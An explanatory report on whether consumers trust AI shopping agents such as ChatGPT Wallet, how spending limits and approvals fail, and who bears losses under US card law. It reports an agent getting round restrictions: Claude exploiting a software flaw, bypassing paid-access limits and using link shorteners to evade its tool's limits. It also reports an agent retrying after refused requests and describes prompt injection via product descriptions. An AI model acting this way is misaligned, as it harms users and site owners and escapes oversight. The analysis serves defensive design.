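The research firms Ipsos, Gartner and Forrester have recently asked people about AI both as a shopping adviser and as a buyer. None of the three names an outside sponsor, though all of them earn their money from companies that want to know how to sell to these consumers. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* summarizes an April survey of online adults but doesn't give the sample size.

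| | Who answered | AI to research products | AI to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ipsos** (Wilson) | 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools, early 2026 | 27% have used it; 43% more would consider it | 9% have had AI buy items automatically; 24% more would consider it; 52% would not |
| **Gartner** | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | 31% would let AI narrow their choice of household supplies | At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for low-stakes products |
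| **Forrester** | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | Many are willing; no figure given | About 75% are uncomfortable with an agent paying by itself |

The questions differ in important ways. Ipsos asked, "Have you used or would you consider using AI tools" for each of a list of shopping tasks, including to "have AI automatically purchase items." This measures whether a person has ever done it, so Wilson goes too far in later calling the 9% "active users." Some of them may also have been thinking of an ordinary subscription.

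Gartner asked about letting AI decide what to buy, which is a bigger step than letting it pay for something the customer has picked. Its sample was also small, so the 11% has a margin of error of three or four percentage points. The result is still striking because it comes from categories such as household supplies and personal care, where Visa's Jack Forestell expects delegation to catch on first.

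Forrester asked whether people would be comfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase if they could set spending limits and rules in advance, and three-quarters said no. Of the survey questions, this one is the closest to what OpenAI is planning. If the result holds up, limits alone won't persuade most people to let an agent buy for them, although OpenAI needs only the remaining quarter to get started.

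Attitudes vary widely between countries. In China, 66% of Ipsos's respondents had let AI buy automatically or would consider it, compared with 16% in Japan and Canada. The US was in the middle, and 9% of Americans had let AI buy automatically.

#### How much Americans would let an agent spend

Ipsos ran a separate poll of 1,500 US adults aged 18 to 65 in February. Only 15% would give an AI full freedom to buy, while the rest wanted to approve purchases or set conditions. Practical Ecommerce reported that 27% of Generation Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers.

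The 557 people who said it would depend on the product or the cost then answered a question about amounts. The most they would allow was:

- under $10, for 22%
- $10 to $49, for 26%
- $50 to $99, for 23%
- $100 to $249, for 16%
- $250 or more, for 8%

The shares add up to 95%, which suggests that each person picked a single band as a ceiling. Someone who would let an agent spend $250 would presumably let it spend $10 too, so nearly everyone in the group would probably allow a very small purchase, not only the 48% who Wilson says would allow purchases under $50. That 48% is more likely the share who would stop short of $50. Roughly a quarter of all the adults in the poll, including the 15% who set no conditions, might let an agent buy the $144 headphones without asking.

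In the same research, Ipsos asked Americans how an AI should pick products, and 62% said it should stick to brands they already bought or to a list they had written. None of the limits OpenAI has described would stop an agent from switching the family to an unfamiliar brand of diapers. Users could name the brand in their instructions, but as with "under $150," the agent might not follow them.

#### Surveys by companies with something to sell

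Other surveys contradict each other. In August, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without approving the individual transaction, based on a survey of more than 2,000 people for the marketing agency Croud. Chain Store Age reported that in a survey for Visa, six in ten US consumers would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

Wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone who would let an agent reorder printer ink once a year can truthfully agree that AI could buy "something." The same person, thinking about their money in general, might also agree that AI should spend nothing without asking. Neither answer is based on experience, so small changes in the question can change the answers a lot.

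Visa's survey found 27% of consumers comfortable with AI spending money autonomously "without limits." If only about 40% would allow any unapproved spending, most of them would apparently be happy with no limit, which is hard to reconcile with Ipsos's finding that people want low limits. It is more likely that respondents answered loosely.

Even the claim that people already shop with AI is less certain than it looks. Forestell wrote that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant to discover products, but Bacudo (2026), in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*, described the same 72% as people who had used an AI assistant, with no mention of shopping. A survey for Riskified, a fraud-prevention company that works with OpenAI on the wallet, gives some independent support. Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026) reported that 61.5%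 of the 2,000 people surveyed in the US and UK had used AI to discover products, while 55% were not comfortable with agents buying for them.

The surveys' sponsors don't all have the same interests. Riskified sells protection, so it can gain when shoppers are worried, while Croud can gain if brands believe that AI is about to change how people buy. But with Croud's as the main exception, the surveys found that many more people want AI's advice than want it to pay.

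### How many purchases agents make

People act even more cautiously than their survey answers suggest. In surveys for Radial, a logistics company, 58% of consumers said they were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but 6% had done so, Chain Store Age reported. Some of the 58% may never have had the chance. Radial also found that 53% would require approval before any purchase went through, so people who are open to ordering through an assistant often want to approve each purchase, much as with today's wallet, rather than delegate it.

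Actual purchases through agents are rarer still. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that in July Mastercard cited research putting agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. The average purchase through an agent was therefore about half the size of the average online purchase, which fits the low spending limits in Ipsos's poll.

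The 0.4% figure is compatible with the 9% of people who told Ipsos they had let AI buy automatically. If 9% of shoppers accounted for all agent purchases, and bought online as often as everyone else, they would be using an agent for about 4% of their orders and placing the rest themselves.

The estimate is rough because "agent-mediated" could cover purchases that people approved as well as ones they delegated. A worldwide figure may also be a poor guide to the US, because more than 20% of Ipsos's respondents in China and India had let AI buy automatically. Retailers can't easily supply a better number. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers see agents on their sites but can't link those visits to purchases. A shopper may compare products through an agent and then buy somewhere else.

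The card networks are better placed to count purchases by agents, at least when an agent pays with a token that the network issued for that purpose. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year but, as Hobart-Williams notes, has not disclosed how many came from agents.

Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, acknowledged in September that people weren't yet letting AI pay by itself. On an earnings call on October 27, he told investors that agentic commerce "is here," but that through 2027 it would remain "very small in the big scheme of the enormous size of our business." He added that it was "still very early in terms of the number of consumers that are doing this." These admissions are more believable because McInerney has good reason to make agents sound promising to investors.

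Both remarks came before ChatGPT Wallet. Neither OpenAI nor its partners appear to have published any figures for the wallet's users or purchases, and there would be little to learn from them after three weeks of limited access. Pro subscribers pay for one of ChatGPT's more expensive plans, so they are probably keener on AI than most people. It would be a bad sign for OpenAI if they ignored the wallet, but their enthusiasm wouldn't mean the general public will like it too.

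### Signs that trust is growing

The total number of purchases will be a poor measure of trust because it will rise whenever OpenAI gives more people access. Suppose 10% of a million eligible users buy something through the wallet in one month. OpenAI then opens it to ten million people, and 5% of them buy something. If each buyer orders once, purchases have risen fivefold, but the share of eligible users who buy has halved.

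Repeat purchases would be more informative, because many people will buy one thing out of curiosity. If most of them buy again within a month or two, and move on from phone cables to groceries or headphones, they presumably find the wallet worth using. Chain Store Age reported that in a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, 31% of consumers said one successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided they had protections such as an instant override. OpenAI could test this by tracking what new users buy after their first order.

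Forrester points out that Apple Pay, though quick and secure, took more than a decade to reach the point where one in four US online adults had used it for a purchase in the past three months. Agent payments could grow just as slowly and still succeed. But Apple Pay only changed how people paid for things they had already chosen, so its success doesn't guarantee that people will let software choose what they buy.

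If OpenAI launches delegation, it will be a stronger test of whether people let agents buy for them. The share of users who switch it on will matter, and so will the spending limits they set. A user who raises the limit from $20 a month to $200 has learned to trust the agent with more money, while one who leaves it at $20 is using it only for small purchases such as batteries.

Even the share of people who turn on delegation could be misleading. If the agent keeps offering to stop checking with them, some will accept just to end the notifications. A better measure would be how many of those who turn it on still have it on a month after the agent's first bad order.

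## Do spending limits and approvals prevent bad purchases?

An agent can get an order wrong in four ways, and the usual controls catch some of them much better than others.

The agent may misunderstand the request and order a child's pair of headphones when the user wanted a wireless pair for a long flight. It may also understand the request but pick a poor product, such as a $140 pair when a better one costs $110 on the same page. Nobody has cheated in that case, and the user may never find out that a better pair was available for less.

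A seller can also mislead the agent. The milder form is a product description that happens to appeal to AI models. The serious form is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or message that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The agent may also exceed its instructions, for example by buying a $170 pair because the reviews are better when the user said "under $150," or by adding a two-year warranty the user didn't request.

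The table shows how each control would deal with each failure. ChatGPT Wallet users have only approval so far.

| | Spending limit | Merchant restriction | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misunderstood request** (a child's headphones) | Misses it if the price is normal | Misses it | Catches it if the mistake shows in the cart |
| **Poor choice** ($140 for the worse pair) | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it, because the cart shows only the chosen pair |
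| **Misled agent** (a worthless pair from a dishonest shop) | Caps the loss | Catches it if the user allows only trusted shops | Catches it if something looks odd to the user |
| **Exceeded instructions** (a $170 pair, or a warranty) | Catches the $170 pair but not a cheap warranty | Catches orders from other shops | Catches it if the user reads the whole cart |

### Spending limits

Visa wrote in June that spending limits and similar rules "keep the buyer in command." These rules cap what a user can lose, but the cap may be much higher than the user expects.

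Suppose a user lets an agent buy headphones without asking, with a limit of $150 per purchase and no limit on the total. The shop's website shows an error after checkout even though the order went through, so the agent keeps trying other shops and places ten orders at $149 each. Every order is within the limit, but the user owes $1,490.

A second limit of $300 a month would have stopped the agent after two orders. Requiring approval would probably have worked too, since most people would wonder why the agent was asking about headphones again. Visa's payment tokens would not have helped, because the agent would have requested new payment details for each order and each request would have matched its purchase. The issuer might have declined the later payments as suspicious, but the user couldn't count on that.

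An agent might also make the same mistake ten times in a few minutes, while a person would need most of an evening. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, makes a similar point about deliberate attacks. People who work on payment fraud already know the types of attack it covers, but automated agents can now carry them out at machine speed.

Tight limits can also block or delay purchases that the user wants. If a parent allows $80 a month for diapers and the price rises to $82, the agent has to stop or ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes this as a general weakness of permissions that people set in advance, which may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses them. Users who tire of these interruptions will probably set their limits higher than they need, and a $200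 limit for diapers would let the agent buy many of the wrong kind.

### How well agents choose

A spending limit that allows a good $140 pair of headphones also allows a bad pair at the same price, so users depend on the agent to choose well. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models choose products when nobody is trying to trick them.

The experimenters built a mock online shop whose page showed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An AI model received a picture of the page and had to choose one product. The experimenters randomized the positions, prices, ratings and labels so that they could work out what had caused each choice. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

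In 2025, the newest models almost never picked the wrong item when the instructions named a budget, a color or a brand. Real users' requests are often vaguer. A request for "good headphones for my dad" depends on facts about the father that the agent may not have.

The models did less well when one product had only a small advantage. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 missed it in about 15% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 29%. These mistakes cost little, since a 1% saving on the $144 headphones is $1.44, and the models made fewer of them as the differences grew.

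A product's position on the page had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and was about five times more likely to choose the same product when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 also chose products in the top row more often, but it chose more often from the left-hand column than from the others.

Labels also affected the models' choices. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" label raised that to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly, to between 8% and 9%. The models apparently counted the shop's own endorsement in a product's favor and advertising slightly against it, even though the experimenters assigned both labels at random.

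Allouah and colleagues also estimated how much a seller could raise the price after moving from the bottom row to the top without losing sales. The increase was about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and roughly 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. If the price could double, a $140 pair of the headphones in the top row would be about as likely to sell as an identical $70 pair in the row below. The researchers varied prices only moderately, so their statistical model is probably unreliable for an increase that large. But even a much smaller effect would cost users money, and a $150 limit would allow the agent to buy either pair.

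Approval is unlikely to prevent this either. The user sees a decent pair of headphones for $140 and has no reason to refuse, because the $70 pair isn't on the screen. OpenAI could make approval more useful by also showing two or three products the agent rejected, with their prices.

These results don't show that agents shop worse than people. The experiment included no human shoppers, and people also favor products that are near the top of a page or have a badge. The models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to what earlier research had found for humans. The mock shop also had no product pages, and the model saw everything it needed in one picture, whereas a real agent can read reviews and compare several shops.

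Newer models have not necessarily solved the problem. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. The models also kept favoring products near the top when they received a plain list of data instead of a picture, so shops that follow OpenAI's advice and upload product feeds may not remove the effect. The choice of model could also matter a lot, since Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25%.

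Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran a similar experiment in a realistic web shop, varying prices, ratings and the kinds of psychological nudges shops use on people. The agents' choices shifted "predictably and substantially." A seller who can predict what sways an agent can exploit the agent.

### Sellers who write for the agent

Allouah and colleagues tested how easily a seller could do this. They gave an AI model the details of one product and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the product's description to appeal more to AI buyers without inventing features. They then compared 200 purchases made with the old description to 200 made with the new one.

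The rewrite made no clear difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, but it produced some large gains in the rest. GPT-4.1's purchases of one mousepad rose by 21.8 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases of one phone cover rose by 23.6. The average gain across all products was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buying model. These results came from a single attempt, so a seller who kept testing new versions might do better, though the advantage could shrink if every competitor did the same.

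Shops have always written descriptions to sell things, and none of this is fraud. A list of trusted merchants wouldn't help, because they will do it too.

Prompt injection is different because the planted text contains instructions for the agent. An AI model reads the user's request and the seller's page as text, and it can confuse the two. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a test of such attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents. Under that protocol, the agent turns what it has understood into a "mandate," a record of the purchase with a digital signature that lets others check that nobody has altered it.

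One attack hid instructions in product descriptions to change how the agent ranked products. It influenced the agent before the signing step, so the mandate had a genuine signature but didn't match what the user wanted. The other attack led the agent to reveal one user's data to another.

The same weakness could affect Visa's system. If planted text has already changed the agent's choice, the agent will accurately report the wrong purchase to Visa, and the purchase will pass every later check.

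Approval gives ChatGPT Wallet users some protection, because a person looks at the cart before the agent can pay. An attack that filled the cart with gift cards would probably fail. A more careful attacker would put an overpriced pair of headphones in the cart of someone who had asked for headphones. Even the users most likely to catch an agent's honest mistake may miss this, because the attacker can choose an item that looks right.

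Planted text can't make the agent reveal a card number it never sees, but the agent may know the user's address, travel dates or reason for a purchase. Neither a spending limit nor a payment approval screen would stop it from revealing those details.

A list of trusted shops would keep the agent from buying at the worst websites. It would help less on a large marketplace, where strangers write many of the listings and reviews. The agent might also read something harmful on a review site and then buy the wrong thing from a trusted shop.

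We can't tell from a test of Google's protocol how often such attacks would succeed against a dot. But even a low success rate could be enough for a dishonest seller, because planted text costs almost nothing to leave in place. As an invented example, if an attack worked on one in 200 visiting agents, a listing that drew 10,000 agents would bring in 50 bad orders.

### Whether people read what they approve

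Approval is the only control in the table that can catch all four failures, so it matters a lot how carefully people use it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of 1,000 purchases, or ten orders (these numbers are also invented). If the user catches 80% of the mistakes at the approval screen, two bad orders go through instead of ten.

Users may catch fewer than 80% of bad orders. A user who has stopped reading the requests and catches only 20% will let eight out of ten through, which is little better than no approval at all. The cost of each mistake also matters. Ten bad orders of $20 each would cost $200 at most, while two of $1,200 each would cost $2,400. Reading the request for an expensive item like the couch is therefore more important than reading one for a cheap item like the batteries.

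The research on how people handle such requests comes mostly from other settings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) sums up three older studies:

- Few people paid attention to the permissions that apps requested during installation, or understood them.
- People tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.
- How well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

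The same paper argues that agents add a new difficulty, because the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in the request. The missing $70 headphones are an example.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files on people's computers, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that let the agent act without asking. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, typically showing a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

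These cases show that people turn off a control when it takes too much of their attention, but they don't measure how often approval works, because something had gone wrong in all of them.

Software professionals gave similar accounts in the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Both interviewees and survey respondents described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the paper, people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit or because they need to keep working, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. The same could be true of the thousand approvals in Forestell's story.

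Purchases should be easier to review than computer commands. Most people buy only a few things a week, while a single session can involve hundreds of commands, and "$144, wireless headphones" is much clearer than a line of code. The wallet's face or fingerprint scan may not make people read more carefully, though, because many unlock their phones the same way dozens of times a day.

People will probably check long orders least carefully. Few will review 40 grocery items every week, especially if the first ten carts were fine. Software could help by highlighting what differs from the last order, such as a new brand, a higher price or an unfamiliar shop.

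The wording of an approval request can also influence the user's decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the experimenters made sure that their requests described the agent's action without recommending approval. A shopping agent has already chosen the product, so it could easily present the cart with an argument for buying it. A plain list of items, prices and return terms would make it easier for the user to refuse.

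Asking for approval less often might also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests saving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. A shopping agent would then need only a quick approval for returnable diapers but extra confirmation for a nonrefundable flight. Visa's idea of a price above which the agent has to ask is a simple version of this, but price is a rough guide, since a $90 concert ticket for the wrong night is a worse mistake than $140 headphones with free returns.

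*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that no product on the market yet adapted its screening to the risk of each action, although this was the only approach that seemed likely to combine few interruptions with strong security. The products it reviewed mostly reduced approval requests by letting users approve all actions of a certain type or letting the agent act freely inside a restricted area. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that using a restricted area cut approval requests in its coding tool by 84%.

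Spending limits would do a similar job in shopping, but only if users choose them well. Many people would think a limit of $150 per purchase was safe, but without a limit on total spending, an agent could keep making purchases of up to $150 each.

Software can also take a different action from the one the user approved, according to research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Visa's check of the shop and the amount would catch many such differences in a purchase, but it would miss a swap between two items at the same price from the same shop.

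### Whether the agent can get around the rules

How well a spending limit protects the user depends on whether separate software enforces it or the agent only has it as an instruction.

In the mock-shop experiment, the newest models almost always stayed within a stated budget, which gives some support for relying on instructions. Other instructions worked less well. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore a product's position on the page, the models still favored products at the top. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but they still preferred certain positions. Models may be better at following a rule they can check against the page, such as a maximum price, than at correcting their own biases.

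The model faced no obstacles in those tests. On the real web, agents meet errors, blocked pages and sold-out products, and some look for a workaround. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did this on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access credential, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to load web pages.

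Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

This evidence has limited relevance to ChatGPT Wallet because Claude is a different company's model, the cases came from tests and internal use, and none of the four categories involves buying something for a user. The report also doesn't show how often Claude behaved this way across all its tasks. Still, the cases show that a capable agent may try to get around a restriction to complete its task. An agent placing an order could do the same with a limit that exists only in its instructions.

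Users of coding agents have noticed something similar. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, then watched the agent try a different approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Anyone who declines a purchase in the wallet should be able to see what the agent does next. It would be fine for the agent to look for a cheaper pair, but not to order the same pair from another shop. The wallet's approval step would at least require the agent to ask again before ordering.

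Spending rules enforced by separate software are safer than instructions to the agent. If text planted on a web page changes what the agent tries to buy, a limit that Visa or OpenAI checks separately still applies.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that they made too little use of fixed rules enforced by software, although researchers have proposed many such systems. The agents relied mainly on asking the user. Often the only alternative was to have another AI model review the action, with little or no user control. A second model can catch some mistakes and assess a purchase in ways a fixed rule can't, but it can also be wrong or be misled by the same planted text.

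Outside enforcement has weaknesses too. Claude got around the tool's limits by using link shorteners to give the pages different addresses. A rule works only if it checks something the agent can't easily change. The payment amount is good to check because the shop can't collect $170 when the payment message lists $150.

*Let the Agent Do It?* describes how an agent can respect every boundary and still do more than the task required. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't prevent this. If a user allows $80 a month at a pharmacy for diapers, an agent could spend $30 on diapers and $50 on vitamins that were on sale. Software could block the vitamins if it could check the cart and had a rule against them, but a user can't write a rule for everything they don't want.

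The limits also cover only money that passes through the wallet. Many people have a card saved with online shops. If a user lets an agent log in to one of those accounts, the agent may be able to order with the saved card without getting a token from the wallet. OpenAI would then need a separate control to stop the agent before it clicks the shop's "buy" button.

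## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly?

Visa usually asks two questions in a dispute: whether the customer meant to buy and whether the merchant handled the sale correctly. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the answer to both may be yes, so they don't settle the dispute. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to "make sure that problem doesn't happen," but this plan leaves open who pays for bad purchases that still happen.

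In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a $5,000 family vacation. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly leaves out checked bags. Every payment goes through properly, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the company whose model misread the request, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider. Wagman writes that no rule decides among them.

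Nobody has written a rule for this case, but the older rules still produce an answer. Usually, the user pays.

### When a credit card charge is unauthorized

ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards, so the main US rules are in Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a card. If a thief buys something online using only the card's details, the cardholder owes nothing.

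A payment is "unauthorized" here if someone other than the cardholder used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Whether the issuer accepted the payment doesn't matter. State law determines who had authority. Broadly, actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, and implied authority covers what reasonably goes with that permission, such as adding a tip when sent to buy dinner. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's behavior led other people to believe.

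Under the commentary, a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker is also liable if that person goes beyond the permission given, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that the person could no longer use the card. If a parent lends a teenager a card for $40 of gas and the teenager buys $300 sneakers with it, the parent owes the $300.

The definition refers to use "by a person," and the obvious candidates when an AI agent buys something are the cardholder and OpenAI. If the agent is only a tool, the cardholder made the purchase, and a cardholder's own purchase can't be unauthorized. If OpenAI made the purchase for the cardholder, the cardholder had given OpenAI the card and permission to use it, as with the teenager. The cardholder probably owes the money either way. The exception would be a purchase the cardholder had refused, because the cardholder could argue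 that nobody had authority to make it.

Apparent authority can also build up over time. An accounting manager had charged personal purchases to her employer's American Express account, and the company had kept paying the bills without objecting. In a 2004 opinion by Judge Rogers, an appeals court held that these payments gave her apparent authority to use the card. By analogy, a user who ignores an agent's strange orders for six months may struggle to argue that the agent was never allowed to place them.

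An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must first investigate. The commentary suggests comparing the purchase with the customer's past spending and checking where the goods went. An agent's mistaken purchase will usually pass both checks. If an agent orders the wrong pair of headphones, for example, the purchase still fits the customer's past spending and the headphones still arrive at the customer's home.

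### Complaints about the goods

A customer who can't call a purchase unauthorized may still be able to dispute what arrived. Regulation Z's billing-error rules cover goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, including the wrong item or the wrong quantity. The customer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to 90 days.

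Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise against the issuer most of the claims they have against the merchant, but this right has more conditions. The cardholder must have tried to settle the matter with the merchant, and the purchase must generally have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The right covers only what the cardholder still owes for the purchase, so a cardholder who has already paid the bill can't use it.

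Both rights concern what the merchant did. If the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered, the customer has no claim against the merchant and therefore none against the issuer. The card networks' chargeback rules have a similar gap. They cover fraud, undelivered goods and goods that don't match their description, and an agent's poor judgment doesn't fit well under any of these.

### Debit cards

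If OpenAI adds debit cards to the wallet, a different regulation, Regulation E, will apply to them. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft owes at most $50 for unauthorized transfers. After that, the maximum rises to $500. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days may face unlimited liability, as America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* explains.

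Regulation E seems more favorable to customers in one respect, because only actual authority counts. But Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* describes an exception. If a customer gives someone an "access device," such as a card or a PIN, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. Somewhat oddly, a customer who carefully linked the same card to an AI agent might have less protection, if linking it counts as handing over an access device.

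### Contracts made by software

Two laws make it difficult for the user to argue instead that the agent's order was never a valid contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

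The official comments on the model law treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. But the drafters foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and they left courts room to interpret the definition to account for those abilities.

The model law also lets a person cancel a transaction after making a mistake with another party's software, if that software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must give notice promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule helps someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page, but it helps much less when the mistake came from the buyer's own software.

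The ordinary law of mistake still applies, and it can excuse a buyer if the seller had reason to know about the error. A shop might have reason to know if it receives an order for 100 identical pairs of headphones for one apartment, but it wouldn't if the order were for one pair of the wrong model.

Under settled law, software can commit its user to a purchase, and cardholders pay when someone they trusted with a card overspends. The law has not yet settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Regulation Z's card-liability section doesn't mention AI agents, and no court appears to have ruled on a purchase like the ones in Wagman's vacation.

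### What OpenAI and the card networks promise

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, make users responsible for transactions that dots carry out for them. Users must provide "appropriate purchase guidance," monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. A user whose dot buys the wrong headphones therefore has to complain to the issuer, which may have no case against the shop. The wallet also has separate terms, which may cover mistaken purchases in more detail.

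Payment companies use similar language. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make the customer, not Stripe, responsible for purchases. Stripe can defend this more easily than a company whose agent chose the purchase, because Stripe handles payment for something the customer chose.

OpenAI's general terms also limit how much a user can recover from the company. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, puts the maximum at $100 or what the user paid OpenAI in the past 12 months, whichever is more, and says OpenAI accepts no liability for indirect losses. Someone who had paid OpenAI $240 in that period could recover at most $240 from it for a wasted $560 plane ticket, and probably nothing for a hotel booking missed as a result. Courts don't always enforce such clauses against consumers, and OpenAI's terms can't remove a cardholder's rights against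 the card issuer.

On April 14, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents, Fortune (2026) reported. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cardholder must first start a return if the merchant allows one. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the agent's error.

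The protection depends on what American Express calls authenticated purchase intent, which Luke Gebb described to Musat of the payments site The Paypers as a "structured, user-approved record" of what the agent may do. The agent has to send this record to American Express, and a purchase that departs from it counts as an error. Under the terms, claims may fail if the request was subjective, with "best" and "really nice" given as examples. A user who asked for "the best headphones under $150" could probably claim for a $170 pair but not for a bad pair within the budget.

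When American Express published these terms, it still described the protection as a future one and hadn't finished the specifications for registering agents. ChatGPT Wallet was the first product to use the same program, so it is an obvious candidate for the protection, but it is unclear whether the protection has started or covers the wallet. According to Apetrei, American Express said in December that wallet purchases carry the card's benefits and protections, subject to the applicable terms, but this may mean only the ordinary protections. OpenAI's promise covers "eligible disputes" with businesses, and the example in Newsroom America is a defective item, which is a problem with the merchant rather than the agent.

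It is also unclear whether Visa or Mastercard has changed its rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes. The changes Forestell described concern tokens and data. At the wallet's launch, Mastercard's Sherri Haymond said an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments," which doesn't commit Mastercard to anything in a dispute. To match the American Express promise, Visa would have to persuade its issuers to cover those mistakes, or cover them itself.

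### The user approved the wrong model

Suppose a user asks for X200 headphones and the agent puts the older X100 in the cart. The wallet shows an X100 for $144. The user doesn't notice the mistake, approves the purchase with a fingerprint, and receives an X100.

The user bears the loss and probably can't recover it through the card system, because the purchase was authorized and the shop delivered what it agreed to. The best remedy is an ordinary return, which takes some time, and the user may have to pay postage.

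The approval record weakens the user's case here because it shows that the X100 was on the screen. It could even defeat a claim under American Express's new protection. The outcome may depend on whether OpenAI's software sends the approved cart or the original request as the record of the user's intent. The purchase matches the cart, but it is an obvious error when compared with the original request for an X200.

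The case changes if the wallet showed an X200 while the shop's cart contained an X100. The record then proves that the user never agreed to buy the X100, but the shop can prove that it received an order for one. The company at fault is OpenAI, which isn't a party to the chargeback. The issuer might absorb the $144 to keep a good customer. Under CFPB commentary, issuers don't have to hold cardholders liable, even where the law would allow it.

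### The agent bought a ticket for the wrong date

Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $600 on flights and tells it to book a trip to a friend's wedding. The agent buys a nonrefundable $560 ticket for the weekend after the wedding. This dispute can arise only once OpenAI launches delegation.

The charge goes on the user's bill, and the airline keeps the money. The agent exceeded its instructions, as the teenager did with the sneakers, but the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent requested.

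Users have the best chance of avoiding a loss if they notice the mistake quickly. A US Department of Transportation rule has long required airlines to let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or hold a fare for that long, if the flight is at least a week away. A clear notification from the agent on the day of the purchase could therefore help the user more than any right to dispute the charge later.

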